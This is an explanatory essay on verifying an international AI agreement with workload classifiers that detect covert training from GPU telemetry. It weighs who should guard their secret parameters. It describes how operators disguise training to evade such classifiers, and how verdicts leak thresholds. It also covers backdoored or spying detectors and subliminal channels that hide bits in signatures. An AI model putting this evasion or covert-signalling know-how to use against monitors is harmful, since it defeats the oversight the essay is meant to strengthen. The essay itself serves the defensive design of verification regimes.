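# Who should hold the secret parameters of AI workload classifiers under an international agreement

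## Workload classifiers and the parts of them that could be kept secret

AI developers train a model by running large amounts of data through it and, after each batch, adjusting the internal numbers (weights) that determine its behaviour. People then use the trained model by giving it questions or documents and collecting its output, which is called inference. Training and inference run on the same specialised chips, mostly graphics processing units (GPUs), which data centres house by the thousand.

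Some proposals for an international agreement on AI would restrict large training runs but permit inference. The most capable models have tended to come from the largest runs, so the size of a run is a rough proxy for the danger of the resulting model. Inspectors can also measure size, whereas nobody can confidently predict what a model will be able to do before it is trained. Existing models already do useful work, which would be lost if every AI chip were switched off to prevent new ones. Scher and Thiergart (2024) argue along these lines in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, and they acknowledge that size is an imperfect proxy. Better algorithms let smaller runs reach the same capability, and some of the danger comes from modifying a model after training or from running it.

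*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out one such rule as a full draft treaty. It comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation which holds that powerful AI built under current conditions would most likely kill everyone. The draft measures training runs in floating-point operations (FLOP), the elementary arithmetic steps of a computation, and prohibits runs above 10^24 FLOP. That is about a third of what was used to train DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model close to the state of the art in 2025. The ceiling is 10^23 FLOP for further training of models that predate the agreement. Runs between 10^22 FLOP and the ceiling need approval and monitoring, and smaller runs need no approval. Sixteen of Nvidia's H100 chips would need about a week to reach 10^22 FLOP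 and two years to reach 10^24. Any cluster larger than that sixteen-chip size would have to be in a declared facility, where verifiers would continuously check what its chips are doing. If the verifiers cannot get sufficient assurance, the operator must power the chips off.

An international agreement can keep permitting some uses of AI chips only as long as somebody can tell them from the prohibited ones. Most chips that run AI can also train it, as MIRI's *Summary* of Scher and Thiergart's work points out, and a rival state has little reason to trust an operator who says that a building full of them does "only inference". A workload classifier is a program that estimates, from measurements of AI chips, whether they are training a model, running one or doing something else. Its detection parameters are whatever determines its classification. The classifier is harder to fool if the inspected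 state cannot see these parameters. But then some person, body or device has to keep them on behalf of governments that distrust each other, and it is far from obvious who or what that custodian should be.

As of December 2026, no agreement or agency of this kind exists. In September, the United States and China agreed to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*) and to open a channel for AI incidents (Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*). Verification between the two countries is still a subject for papers such as *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), which covers its possibilities and limits.

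### From telemetry to verdict

Most of the research looks for signs of training that inspectors could detect from outside, without reading the code that the chips run, because governments may come to guard that code as closely as the positions of their nuclear weapons.

Training can be distinguished from inference because it involves extra work. Inference consists only of forward passes, in which data flows through the model to produce an output. Training adds a backward pass, which works out how each weight should change and takes roughly twice the arithmetic of the forward pass, and then an optimizer update, which changes the weights. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, found that the update is the clearest sign of training. During the update, the chip mostly moves data in and out of memory, and its power draw dips.

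*Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) describes a workload classifier based on signs of this sort. It uses telemetry, the readings a chip gives about itself. Once a second it collects nine of them: how busy the processor and the memory are, how much memory is in use, power draw, temperature, two clock speeds, and the data flowing in each direction between the chip and its host computer. A thirty-second window therefore holds 270 numbers, none of which reveals the model or its data.

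The program computes 166 summary quantities, called features, from each window. Of these, 117 are basic statistics, thirteen for each of the nine signals, such as the average, the spread and the highest value. Others measure whether power rises and falls at regular intervals, how steeply memory use climbs, or how much of the time the chip is idle.

The features then go into a random forest, a collection of several hundred decision trees. Each tree is a branching series of yes-or-no tests learned from recordings of known workloads. One forest separates AI work from everything else, such as scientific simulation or cryptocurrency mining, and a second separates the AI work into training and inference. Rahman and Tajdari gave the second forest only the shapes and rhythms of power and memory use, not the absolute levels, so that an operator cannot pass training off as inference simply by drawing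 as much power as an inference chip would. The output is a score between 0 and 1, the estimated probability of training. A score above a chosen threshold raises an alarm, so a score of 0.4 would raise one at a threshold of 0.3 but not at 0.5. A regulator looking for covert training would set the threshold low and accept false alarms, while a cloud company would set it high to spare its customers from them.

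An inspecting state would have trouble hiding the nine readings, since every recent Nvidia chip provides them and the operator can see them too. It could more easily hide the times and places of checks. An operator who does not know which chips the inspectors will examine, at what hours, or when one window ends and the next begins cannot fit forbidden work into the gaps.

The choice of features could also stay secret. In Rahman and Tajdari's tests, one evasion program hid the growth in memory use that had been a sign of training by claiming memory long before it was needed. They then added features that track how quickly memory use levels off. An evader who doesn't know about those features has no particular reason to disguise what they measure.

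The labelled recordings used to train the forests could also be kept secret. Rahman and Tajdari used 1,404 runs, 421 of which were training in disguise. Anyone who saw these examples could learn which disguises the inspectors had anticipated and infer which they had not. A thief could also use them to train a close copy of the classifier without access to the original, so there is little point in keeping the forests secret unless the examples are kept secret too.

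The learned weights (in a random forest, the tests in the trees) are the most obvious secret. The threshold is the smallest, a single number that the inspectors can change without retraining anything. But an operator who has a copy of the classifier and knows the threshold can work out exactly how much training will pass.

The secret part can also be a rule added to a public detector. Gargiulo and Kulp clamp a probe around the power cable and record the current ten million times a second, because the operator's software reports the chip's own readings and could forge or replay them. Their forest classifier often missed a light form of training disguised by mixing it with inference, so they added a separate rule that looks for the power dip of the optimizer update and overrides the forest when it finds one. An inspectorate could publish its forest and keep such a rule secret.

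One argument for secrecy is that operators who can read a detector can privately adjust a disguised workload until it evades detection. But publishing a detector lets outsiders find its weaknesses and help fix them. Rahman and Tajdari released theirs for this reason, with an accuracy of about 98%, and invited other researchers to defeat it.

### Approved signatures instead of a secret detector

Scher and Thiergart doubt that a classifier of this sort, built by one state on its own chips, would work reliably when used to inspect another state. The inspected state may use different chips, software and models from those the classifier was trained on. It can also cheat in ways that waste much of its computing power. Suppose that training keeps a chip's arithmetic units 40% busy and inference keeps them 20% busy. An operator could slow training to match the lower figure. The run would then take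 twice as long, but a determined government might well accept the delay.

Their alternative is to record what permitted workloads look like. The operator runs its usual workloads, for example one particular model answering questions on a cluster of 128 chips, while an inspector with temporary access to the code confirms that this is what is running. The inspector also records power draw, network traffic and similar measures, which become that workload's signature. After that, the inspector doesn't need access to the code and only checks whether the chips stay close to an approved signature. If they don't, or if the operator introduces a new kind of workload, the inspector looks at the code again.

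The operator ran the reference workloads and could have measured them too, so the signature is hardly a secret from the operator. The scheme also doesn't need a secret list of cheating methods. Cheating is still harder than with an ordinary classifier, because the forbidden work must resemble one specific permitted workload rather than just look unlike training.

Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, tested the idea on a single GPU with a small model. The detector learned only from recordings of declared work, which consisted of reading prompts, generating text and standing idle. It flagged at least 99.9% of the five-second windows that contained training, including training under five kinds of disguise. The disguises were not tuned to the detector, so the experiment does not show how well an operator who had studied the detector could evade it.

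The weak point is the reference recording, which is made on the operator's own chips. Kimpson set the alarm threshold from 340 windows of honest work, then added 18 windows of training. Detection of the best-hidden run, in which training shared the chip with ordinary inference, fell to zero, and no alarm warned the inspector. A trial run of obvious training did not expose the fault, because the monitor still caught that training. Kimpson concludes that inspectors must witness the recording while the operator cannot train, and must then test the monitor on hidden work that closely resembles the permitted kind. An inspectorate might prefer to keep those test workloads secret too.

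Another drawback of this scheme is that an alarm means only that the chip did something undeclared. Kimpson's monitor was in alarm almost continuously during harmless computing that was missing from the reference. After each such alarm, an inspector may have to go back to the code, and Scher and Thiergart suggest that inspectors who have seen it might live on site with restricted communication home. Approved signatures therefore still leave secrets to guard, but part of the task shifts from protecting the inspectors' secrets to protecting the operator's.

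### Four tasks, three failures

If some detection parameters stay secret, someone has to create, store, use and replace them, though one custodian need not do all four. Creating them means collecting examples, choosing features, fitting the classifier and setting its threshold. Using them risks exposure because the parameters and the telemetry must be brought together on one machine, perhaps in a jointly guarded neutral data centre. Replacing them, known as rotation, happens on a schedule or after a suspected theft, and is necessary because any detector will become less effective as new chips and new ways to disguise workloads appear.

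The arrangement can fail if the classifier leaks to the inspected state. Rahman and Tajdari call it a disaster for governance if a developer infiltrates the agency, steals the classifier and shapes its training to evade that exact program. With access to the classifier's internals (white-box access), the developer can test ways to evade it as often as it likes.

The maker may also have rigged the classifier. Rahman and Tajdari mention a compromised version with a backdoor. Such a classifier might, for example, return "inference" whenever a faint pattern known only to its maker appears in the power draw. A maker could as easily rig one to falsely accuse a rival.

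The detector may also hide a program that spies on the inspected facility. This risk is plausible even when inspectors take only physical measurements. Gargiulo and Kulp cite earlier research that recovered the design and even the weights of neural networks from such measurements, though slow telemetry presumably reveals much less than a probe that samples millions of times a second. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) therefore call for extensive vetting and tight constraints on any monitoring device.

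To vet a detector, the inspected state has to read it. The more of the detector an agreement hides from that state, the less the state can do to check that it works as claimed and sends out nothing except verdicts.

A mutual agreement makes this worse, because each state is both inspector and inspected and would like to read the detector that monitors its own chips. If the two states build one detector together, both will know how the program that inspects them works. If each builds its own and keeps it secret, each must accept a program from its rival that it cannot read. Handing the work to an international body does not by itself solve the problem. In the draft by Scher and colleagues, a technical body chooses the verification methods, but the United States and China jointly appoint its head and each can veto its decisions. The two governments with the strongest motive to learn the detection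 parameters would therefore supervise the people who set them.

### Four cryptographic tools

Cryptographers have devices that ease parts of this problem, and four of them recur in proposals for handling secret rules.

A commitment is a short string that a party publishes to bind itself to a hidden value, such as a file of thresholds. When the party later reveals the value, anyone can check it against the string, so the party cannot substitute another value without being detected.

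Secret sharing splits a secret into shares for several holders, so that a set number of them can rebuild it together. Any smaller group learns nothing about the secret from its shares.

Secure computation lets several parties compute a result without showing one another their inputs. The inspected state could supply telemetry, and a custodian could supply the detection parameters. Both would learn the verdict without seeing each other's data.

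A zero-knowledge proof lets one party prove to another that a statement about hidden data is true without revealing anything else about the data. A custodian could use one to show that a classifier's verdict came from the parameters the custodian had committed to, while keeping those parameters secret.

All four methods protect a set of parameters after somebody has chosen it. If the classifier's maker planted a backdoor, it will still be there even if the custodians commit to the classifier, split it into shares, run it in secret and prove that they ran it faithfully.

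## The 2026 GPU telemetry experiment: what a stolen classifier is worth

Keeping detection parameters secret takes money and diplomatic effort, so it matters how much an inspectorate would lose if they leaked. In June 2026, Rahman and Tajdari published a test of this, in which they gave an evader the internals of their own classifier.

The experiment covered training, inference and other work on nine models of Nvidia GPU, ranging from a laptop chip to large data-centre chips. The 1,404 runs took about 117 hours of chip time. A random forest of 400 trees classified thirty-second windows from runs that were not in its training data, and got 98.2% of them right. It missed about 1% of the windows from AI training runs and raised false alarms on about 3% of the others.

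That test was fairly easy, because the forest had already trained on other examples of the same disguises, whereas a real evader would probably try something new. So Rahman and Tajdari grouped the disguises into twenty families. For each family, they trained a classifier on everything else and tested it on the family they had left out. The average detection rate was 95.2% across the eighteen families that came from an evader without white-box access. The rate fell below 90% for three of those eighteen, and the lowest was 59%.

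The disguises came from a five-round contest. In each round the evader looked for weaknesses in the current classifier, and the defender then retrained it, sometimes with extra features. The evader had white-box access only in the fifth round. The table gives the detection rates for the most and least successful disguises in each round.

| Round | Detection by the existing classifier | Detection after retraining, with the tested disguise left out |
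|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6–96% | 59–100% |
| 2 | 20–95% | 80–100% |
| 3 | 48–57% | 87–100% |
| 4 | 71–100% | 98–100% |
| 5 (white-box access) | 6–100% | 43–87% |

Whenever the defender could train on examples of a disguise, detection of that disguise rose to 100%.

### The value of secrecy and the value of replacement

By the fourth round, even the best new disguise failed 71% of the time. With white-box access, the best disguise failed only 6% of the time, the same as in the first round, when the classifier had never seen a disguise. Some white-box disguises still failed every time, but an evader with a private copy of the classifier would use only the ones that work.

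The fall to 6% roughly measures the value of secrecy. The last column of the table roughly measures the value of rotation, because the evader designed the white-box disguises against the old classifier and had not seen the retrained one. The 43% and 87% are averages over the three and eight variants in the two white-box families. The disguises lost much of their value when the defender changed the classifier, even though the new version had not been trained on that family of disguise. They lost all of their value once the defender had recordings of the disguise to train on.

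Neither measure isolates the effect of secrecy. Nobody tested the same disguises with and without access to the classifier's internals, so some of the fall to 6% may be due to better ideas rather than that access. But the same two researchers played both sides, so even in the earlier rounds their evader knew far more about the classifier than an outsider would. Secrecy might be worth more against an outsider than the table suggests.

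The figures for rotation may be too favourable. When Rahman and Tajdari tested one white-box family, they had already retrained the classifier on examples from the other. An inspectorate that hadn't noticed the theft would have no such examples. The experiment also stopped before the evader could steal the retrained classifier. Rahman and Tajdari say more white-box rounds would be needed to learn whether an evader with access can always win, and how much training speed it would have to give up.

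A training run that lasts months gives inspectors many chances to detect it, but a disguise that fools a classifier once will tend to fool it again on the same chip. If the 43% detection rate applied independently to every check, a disguise would survive ten checks only about 0.4% of the time. A single alarm also proves little, because the classifier raises false alarms on 3% of honest windows.

### Eight chips and honest readings

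The largest machine in the experiment had eight GPUs, whereas the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would routinely monitor only clusters larger than sixteen H100 chips. Rahman and Tajdari expect large runs to be easier to recognise, because the chips must constantly exchange data. Their classifier caught at least 99.6% of disguised training spread over several chips, even when it hadn't been trained on the disguise being tested. But none of those disguises came from the white-box round, so the experiment doesn't show how much a stolen classifier would help someone running a large cluster.

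The evader also wrote every disguise in PyTorch, a standard machine learning toolkit, whereas a government could employ engineers to write lower-level code that changes how the chip carries out each operation. All the chips were Nvidia models released since 2020, so the results may not carry over to chips from Huawei or Google. There is better evidence that they carry over between Nvidia chips, because a classifier trained on eight of the nine chip models was more than 99% accurate on the ninth.

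The most important assumption is that the telemetry has not been falsified. Rahman and Tajdari list three protections that a real system would need. The monitor must read the counters through a path the operator can't tamper with, the chip must sign the readings so that nobody can substitute old ones, and the hardware must check that the monitoring software is genuine. Without these protections, keeping the classifier's parameters secret would not help the inspectors.

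Current chips don't provide all of this. Manifund's *adversarially robust workload classification using hardware sensors* tells potential donors that weaknesses in Nvidia's software and in any operating system could let an evader forge the readings, so Rahman is now planning a rig with a thermal camera, microphones and magnetic sensors. A cheap outside instrument can also help. On one desktop computer, Rahman and Tajdari compared the GPU's power readings with those of a smart plug at the wall. Some disguises made the rest of the computer work much harder, and only the plug recorded the extra power.

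### Disaster or normal condition

Rahman and Tajdari treat white-box access as the result of espionage and call it a "disaster scenario for governance". Rival states could instead make it a condition of signing. If both governments insist on vetting the detector themselves, every operator will have white-box access from the first day, and the agreement will have to work despite that.

The natural design is then to publish the measurements and the algorithm and keep secret only which chips the inspectors will check and when. The inspectors can choose these at random for each audit. A spy would find no file worth stealing, because past selections don't help predict future ones. Both sides could also search the published detector for backdoors.

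Secret sampling works well against an operator who trains openly between checks. Suppose inspectors examine one window in a hundred, chosen at random, and the detector catches 99% of undisguised training. A chip that trained openly for 500 windows, a little over four hours, would have about a 0.7% chance of escaping detection.

But random sampling does not help against a disguise that the detector cannot recognise, because the disguise will pass in whichever windows the inspectors choose. Cryptographers publish their ciphers and keep only the keys secret, and a new key restores a cipher to full strength. The comparison with cryptography fails here because a new sampling schedule does not make the detector any better at recognising the disguise.

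A public detector therefore has to rely on the physical constraints of training. An operator can spread out the extra computation that training needs, or do less of it, but can't eliminate it, and either change slows training. The four disguises that Gargiulo and Kulp tested slowed it by 28% to 69%, which would make a run take roughly 1.4 to 3.3 times as long. That delay might ruin a company, but a government that wants a forbidden model for military reasons might accept it.

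Which white-box results to plan for depends on which view is right. If the detector is public, the operator always has the current version, and the relevant figure is the 6%. If the parameters are secret and the custodian replaces them after a theft, the relevant figures are closer to the 43% and 87%. Publication brings in help from outside researchers, but a state that found a good disguise would keep quiet about it.

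Hidden parameters therefore seem worth having if both states will accept them. But making the agreement depend on them would be unwise, partly because they can leak even without a break-in.

### Leaks that need no theft

The inspected state learns a little about the classifier from every verdict it sees. A yes-or-no verdict carries at most one bit of information, and it carries that much only when both answers are equally likely. Borderline workloads therefore reveal the most, because their verdicts are the hardest to predict. An operator who is already 97% sure that a workload will pass gains only about a fifth of a bit, on average, from seeing the verdict.

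A few yes-or-no verdicts can give an operator enough information to evade the classifier. If the operator has a copy of the forest and lacks only the threshold, which is one of a hundred possible values, it can find the threshold with seven well-chosen verdicts, because each can halve the range. Reconstructing all 400 trees this way would take far more verdicts, but an evader needs only one disguise that passes. If one in ten of the disguises it tries would work, it will need about ten attempts on average.

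Failed attempts set off alarms, which should discourage experiments, but the draft by Scher and colleagues requires no approval for training runs below 10^22 FLOP. An operator could therefore run small, legal training jobs on monitored chips and note which ones attract inspectors. Keeping the verdicts confidential would not fully prevent this, because the operator could infer from an inspector's visit that something had raised an alarm.

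Inspectors can limit the leak by giving fewer verdicts. A chip produces 2,880 thirty-second windows a day, so an operator who saw every verdict could gain up to 2,880 bits a day from each chip. One verdict a month for a whole site would reveal at most twelve bits a year. Inspectors would have to pool the results anyway, since at a false-alarm rate of 3% an honestly used chip would set off almost ninety alarms a day. *Defending Against the Unknown Enemy*, a paper by Bowers, van Dijk and colleagues on protecting passwords and cryptographic keys, also recommends limiting what an attacker can observe.

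A state accused of cheating will want to know why, and explanations can leak far more than one bit. Glama's *WorkloadTruth* describes a simple open-source tool, inspired by Rahman and Tajdari's paper, that reports its confidence with each verdict and lists the thresholds that led to it. These details help a company check whether its computing jobs are correctly labelled, but an inspectorate that disclosed them would gradually reveal how its detector works.

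Parameters can also leak through public research, because an inspected state can use it to build a similar classifier and practise against that. Rahman and Tajdari list the kinds of features they used and the settings of the forest. They also say they released the classifier, although according to Glama the trained weights and the dataset never appeared. Their absence would be only a modest obstacle, because the programs that generate the workloads are public and 117 hours of chip time is negligible for a state with thousands of GPUs.

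Such a copy could be nearly as accurate as the original. When Rahman and Tajdari trained a different kind of tree-based classifier on the same recordings, it scored 98.1%, against 98.2% for the random forest. They did not test whether a workload disguised to fool one classifier would also fool the other. This often happens in other areas of machine learning, and it seems likely here too, since both classifiers learned from the same examples.

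Gargiulo and Kulp published all 1,610 of their power recordings, including 680 of disguised training. *Open telemetry as a first metrological layer*, a proposal on the web forum LessWrong, calls for publicly funded computing centres to build a shared archive of labelled telemetry, perhaps starting in Switzerland. The archive would help researchers build better detectors and give both governments a common basis for discussion, but it would also give evaders good material for a practice copy.

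A poor copy is less useful to an evader. The tool on Glama's page uses a handful of fixed rules, and in its developers' simulated tests it mistook every disguised training run for inference. An evader who practised against it would learn very little about a better detector. A custodian who retrained a forest on public data and kept it secret would protect almost nothing, because outsiders could do the same. To stay ahead of the better copies, the custodian needs something outsiders can't reproduce, such as unpublished examples of disguises or features that nobody has guessed.

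### How often to replace the parameters

Custodians can't rely on replacing the parameters after a leak, because they may not notice it. Van Dijk, Juels and colleagues (2013) studied this problem as a game in *FlipIt*. An attacker can take a secret at any time without the defender noticing, and the defender can regain control by replacing it. Each move counts against the player who makes it. *FlipIt* advises designers to assume that attackers will repeatedly steal everything, including cryptographic keys.

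A simple calculation shows what regular replacement can achieve. Suppose that secret parameters leak at a constant rate of h per month and that the custodian replaces them every T months. The probability that they have leaked by time t after a replacement is 1 − e^(−ht). Averaging this over the whole period from 0 to T gives the share of time during which the inspected state has the current parameters:

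1 − (1 − e^(−hT))/(hT)

If h = 0.05, there is one leak every twenty months on average. With yearly replacement, hT is 0.6 and the share is about 25%. With replacement every three months, hT is 0.15 and the share is about 7%. Monthly replacement reduces it to 2.5%. When hT is small, the share is roughly hT/2, so halving the interval roughly halves the share.

The value of h is invented because nobody has measured how often such secrets leak. The formula also assumes that the rate stays constant and that making a new version can't leak the secret. But every replacement involves people who collect examples, test the new classifier and deliver it. If each replacement has a 5% chance of leaking immediately, the share of exposed time rises to about 29% for yearly replacement and 12% for quarterly replacement, and no schedule could bring it below 5%. Each new version also needs checking for backdoors,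 which could make monthly replacement impractical between governments that distrust each other.

A further assumption is that the thief doesn't time the theft. Bowers and colleagues point out that a predictable schedule fails against an attacker who can strike right after every replacement, so they recommend irregular intervals. But replacing the parameters at completely random moments, once a year on average, would raise the exposed share at h = 0.05 from 25% to 37.5%, because some versions would stay in use far too long. Moderate variation around a fixed interval is probably the best compromise.

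The average can understate the benefit of rotation. A forbidden training run may last many months, so if the custodian replaces the parameters every three months, a disguise has to get past several versions. An operator could pause the run after each replacement and resume it after the next leak, but this would add to the delay. If the inspectors have kept the old telemetry, they can also recheck it with the new version.

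Replacement must also change what the classifier looks for. Retraining the same forest on the same examples would produce different trees but probably similar classifications, and a disguise that evaded the old version might well evade the new one. Refreshing the shares of an unchanged secret, a technique for protecting cryptographic keys, would not help once the secret had leaked. Rahman and Tajdari's defender added new examples and new features, but the retrained classifier still missed 57% of one family of white-box disguises when its training data included no examples of that family. The formula treats every replacement as a complete recovery, so it is too optimistic here.

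Above all, the calculation assumes that replacement ends the leak, which is reasonable if a hacker copied a file and then lost access, but wrong if the leak comes from an insider. *BG-FlipIn* (Jiao, Chen and Hong, 2025) extends the game to include an insider who gives away part of the secret while the defender still holds it. The insider may have acted out of malice, taken a bribe, or clicked on a fraudulent link.

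Suppose an insider at the inspectorate needs one month to pass on each new version. If the parameters were replaced yearly, the inspected state would have the current version 92% of the time. Quarterly replacement would reduce that to 67%, compared with 7% in the original calculation. The inspectorate would have to replace the parameters at least once a month to keep the state from ever having the current version. Alternatively, it could change the people with access as well as the parameters, so that whoever leaked one version could not see the next.

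## The Oxford proposal: public machinery and secret tests in a neutral data centre

One way to limit what an insider can leak is to keep fewer things secret. In *Verification for International AI Governance* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, July 2025), Harack, Trager and colleagues separate the machinery of verification from the content of its tests. They recommend building the computers, software and procedures in the open, where rival governments, independent experts and people seeking cash rewards can look for flaws. At least some of the test content would stay private, because a state that knows the questions can prepare a system that answers them correctly and still breaks the rules. Major states should therefore have their own tests that no other state ever sees.

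Most of the tests they discuss examine a state's models, training data or code directly. In 2025 they doubted that even detailed power readings could reliably show what a chip was doing, although the 2026 experiments have since done so under laboratory conditions. But they also suggest sending sensor readings through the same protected process. A workload classifier would fit that process, with recorded telemetry replacing the model and the detection parameters serving as the secret test.

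Harack and colleagues made pessimistic assumptions, for example that armed forces would use AI for secret work and that a treaty might have to cover it. They still think that five years of serious effort could make rules about computing in data centres verifiable, which was not possible with the technology of 2025.

### From commitment to verdict

The scheme needs two data centres. One belongs to the inspected state and does that state's ordinary AI work. The other is the neutral data centre, which both states monitor and control and which is preferably in a country aligned with neither. In normal operation, nothing enters or leaves the neutral data centre without the consent of both states. Engineers from the two states inspect the hardware in both buildings, and cameras and other sensors then monitor it for tampering.

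The process begins in the inspected state's data centre, where the equipment produces commitments to the data it handles. Recent AI chips could do this through confidential computing, which runs a program in a sealed environment that even the chip's owner cannot read, and certifies which program ran. Alternatively, special network equipment could keep a full copy of the traffic for the operator and send only commitments to the inspecting state. For a workload classifier, the device recording the telemetry would have to commit to each batch of readings immediately.

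The inspected state later sends the encrypted data itself to the neutral data centre. Machines there check it against the commitments, which would reveal any changes made since the recording. The inspecting state sends its tests, and the machines run them on the data in a sealed environment. They then give both states the results and delete the sensitive data.

Before the run, both states can review the code. Each may hide sensitive parts of its own code and data from the other, but must commit to the hidden parts.

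| Stage | Who can read the secret tests |
|---|---|
| Writing the tests | The inspecting state's own staff |
| Reviewing the program | Both states read the open code, but only the inspecting state can read the parts it has hidden |
| Running the tests | Nobody, as long as the sealed environment holds |
| Announcing the result | Nobody new, though each verdict reveals a little about the tests |
| Settling a dispute about a hidden test | Possibly a human assessor acting for the inspected state |

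The security of the sealed environment depends on the chips that provide it. *Verification of Frontier AI*, a 2025 brief by the UN Scientific Advisory Board, says that confidential computing is unlikely to withstand everything a state could do to break it. Nvidia did not design the version on its H100 chips to resist sophisticated physical attacks. Harack and colleagues assume that a competent state with unrestricted physical access could defeat any protection in the hardware. Both states would therefore have to guard the building, and each might reserve the right to wipe or destroy every memory device inside it.

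China would also have to trust that the neutral data centre's hardware contained no American backdoor. An American company designs those chips, and nobody knows how to check the billions of transistors inside one without destroying it.

A workload classifier may avoid this problem, because it needs far less computing power than a test of a large AI model. It could run on older, simpler chips, whose circuits inspectors can photograph and check. Suppose a forest of 400 trees, each needing about twenty comparisons, classifies every thirty-second window from 100,000 GPUs. It would process about 3,300 windows a second, which requires about 27 million comparisons a second, plus the work of computing the features. A handful of personal computers from the late 1990s could probably handle this. It is still unclear how complex a chip can be before inspectors can no longer check it this way.

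Disputes could also expose the secret tests. If the inspected state suspects that a hidden test is improper, Harack and colleagues suggest that a human assessor might examine it on that state's behalf. The assessor would work inside the neutral data centre and send out one bit per judgement, perhaps by raising a flag that observers can see from far away. But an assessor's memory cannot be wiped, so the possible precautions range from a few years' ban on working for any state or major AI company to years of living in isolation, which Harack and colleagues consider unworkable in most cases.

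An assessor could not memorise 400 trees, but could much more easily remember the threshold, the unusual features and the list of disguises in the training examples. The custodian would therefore be wise to replace the parameters after every such examination.

### A program the inspected state cannot read

The inspected state has its own reason to fear a hidden test. Harack and colleagues give the example of a test that checks whether a military AI model recognises a particular camouflage pattern. The inspecting state would learn about a weakness in its rival's defences and nothing about compliance.

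Telemetry is open to similar abuse. A hidden classifier could return "training" whenever the readings matched the rhythm of a known military program, and the inspecting state would learn from the false alarm where that program was running. The timing of readings can also reveal where chips are. Harack and colleagues consider a scheme in which armed forces keep AI chips in shipping containers at secret locations, with sensors that report tampering. A rival could set off an electromagnetic pulse or a minor earthquake and note exactly when each container's sensors registered it. By repeating this in a few different places, it could work out where the containers were. Harack and colleagues recommend less precise sensors and extreme scrutiny of the code that analyses the readings, but scrutiny is difficult if part of that code is secret.

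How much the inspected state can scrutinise depends on what the states count as machinery and what they count as content. The distinction is obvious for a list of exam questions but less clear for a random forest, which is a short program that reads its trees from a file. The inspecting state could publish the program, hide the file and truthfully say that it had disclosed all the code. The inspected state would still not know how the classifier reached its verdicts.

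It would be better to publish every step before and after the trees run. The inspected state could then see how the machine computes the 166 features and that only a yes-or-no verdict leaves the building, so it would know that the hidden part can reveal at most one bit per verdict. The disadvantage is that an evader would learn the features, which the custodian might have preferred to hide.

Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, calls for a similar property, filterability, which means that the inspected state should be able to verify what a monitoring channel collected, kept and disclosed. Daley also warns that a rival can learn more from a series of narrow results by combining them with satellite images, power consumption or hiring records, and that future AI systems may extract more from old data than today's can.

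Limiting the output does not guarantee an honest verdict. Harack and colleagues describe this as the problem of who watches the watchers and offer only partial answers. Assessors from neutral countries might be allowed to read more than either rival would show the other. States could write programs that test one another's tests. They could also replace part of a hidden test at random with a public equivalent and check whether the test's behaviour changes sharply.

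Random replacement would catch only crude rigging of a workload classifier. Even two honestly trained classifiers as accurate as the pair that Rahman and Tajdari trained could disagree on up to 3.7% of windows. A backdoor that affected one window in a thousand would go unnoticed among those disagreements.

Another suggestion is to make the inspecting state commit to its test before it sees the program that will examine the test. An inspecting state with an improper test must then either risk exposure or refuse an examination that looks reasonable. Each examining program is useful only once, though, because the inspecting state can prepare its next test with that program in mind. Zero-knowledge proofs might also help show that a hidden test is fair, although Harack and colleagues considered them impractical at scale in 2025.

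### The hidden channel in treaty sensors

Cryptographers met a version of this problem during the Cold War. Sandia National Laboratories, an American weapons laboratory, worked on sensors that one country would place on another's territory to monitor a ban on nuclear tests. The monitoring country had to be sure that the host had not forged the readings, and the host had to be sure that the sensor sent only the agreed information. Sandia's solution was to give the host a key that let it decrypt and check the messages but not create new ones.

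Simmons (1985), in *The Subliminal Channel and Digital Signatures*, showed how to defeat this check. Suppose the sensor secretly has two encryption keys, and a reading encrypted with either one decrypts to the same result. The sensor uses one key to send a 0 and the other to send a 1. The host decrypts the message, finds the expected reading and lets it through. The receiver works out which key the sensor used and learns one hidden bit.

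Digital signatures, which prove who sent a message, can carry much more. In a scheme by ElGamal, the signer has a secret key u and picks a new random number r for every message m. The signature consists of two numbers. The first, x, depends on r and on public values, and the second, y, solves the equation

m = ux + ry (mod p − 1)

Here p is a public prime number, and "mod p − 1" means only the remainder after division by p − 1 counts. Simmons put a secret message in place of r. An accomplice who knows u can solve the equation for the message, while everyone else sees only a valid signature. The hidden message can be about as long as the open one.

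*The history of subliminal channels* (Simmons, 1998) traces the discovery of these channels to a 1978 American plan that would have let the Soviet Union count the Minuteman missiles in a field of 1,000 silos without learning which silos held them. Ten hidden bits would have been enough to identify one silo. According to ScienceBlogs (2018), a reader who knows about Cold War missiles doubts the background to this story, and the US National Security Agency assumed that the channel would be easy to block in practice.

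The neutral data centre would run the same risk if it sent its verdicts as signed digital messages, because information could be hidden in the signatures. A flag on the roof has no signature, but its timing could still carry information. Someone who can choose the minute within an hour when the flag is raised can send almost six bits. The states would have to fix the time of each announcement as well as its form.

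*How to insure that data acquired to verify treaty compliance are trustworthy* describes Simmons's later solution to the forgery problem. Each party adds its own authentication to the readings and needs to trust only the part it contributed. Nobody can forge the data undetected unless all the parties collude. The method does not require keeping any data secret from the participants, so it could protect telemetry that both states may see. But it would not help the inspected state judge a hidden classifier.

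Vavrek, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Differential Fuzz Testing to Detect Tampering in Sensor Systems*, propose detecting tampering in several components of a treaty measurement system at once by presenting the system with challenges and examining its responses. A similar test might show that a classifier had changed since both states accepted it, but it could not rule out that the classifier was already rigged at that point.

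### Rival state or international body

Harack and colleagues distinguish direct from indirect verification. In direct verification, a rival state or an international body itself examines a state's detailed behaviour. Indirect verification goes through an intermediary, usually a domestic regulator. They expect inspecting states to prefer direct verification because it gives more reliable information, and inspected states to prefer indirect verification because it helps them protect their most valuable secrets.

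The indirect kind looks unsuitable for a classifier with secret parameters. The regulator would belong to the inspected state, so handing it the classifier would effectively give that state white-box access.

Harack and colleagues do not choose between a rival state and an international body. They think an institution is most valuable when three or more states must follow complicated procedures together. It has to be open enough for its members to trust it, but secure enough to do sensitive work.

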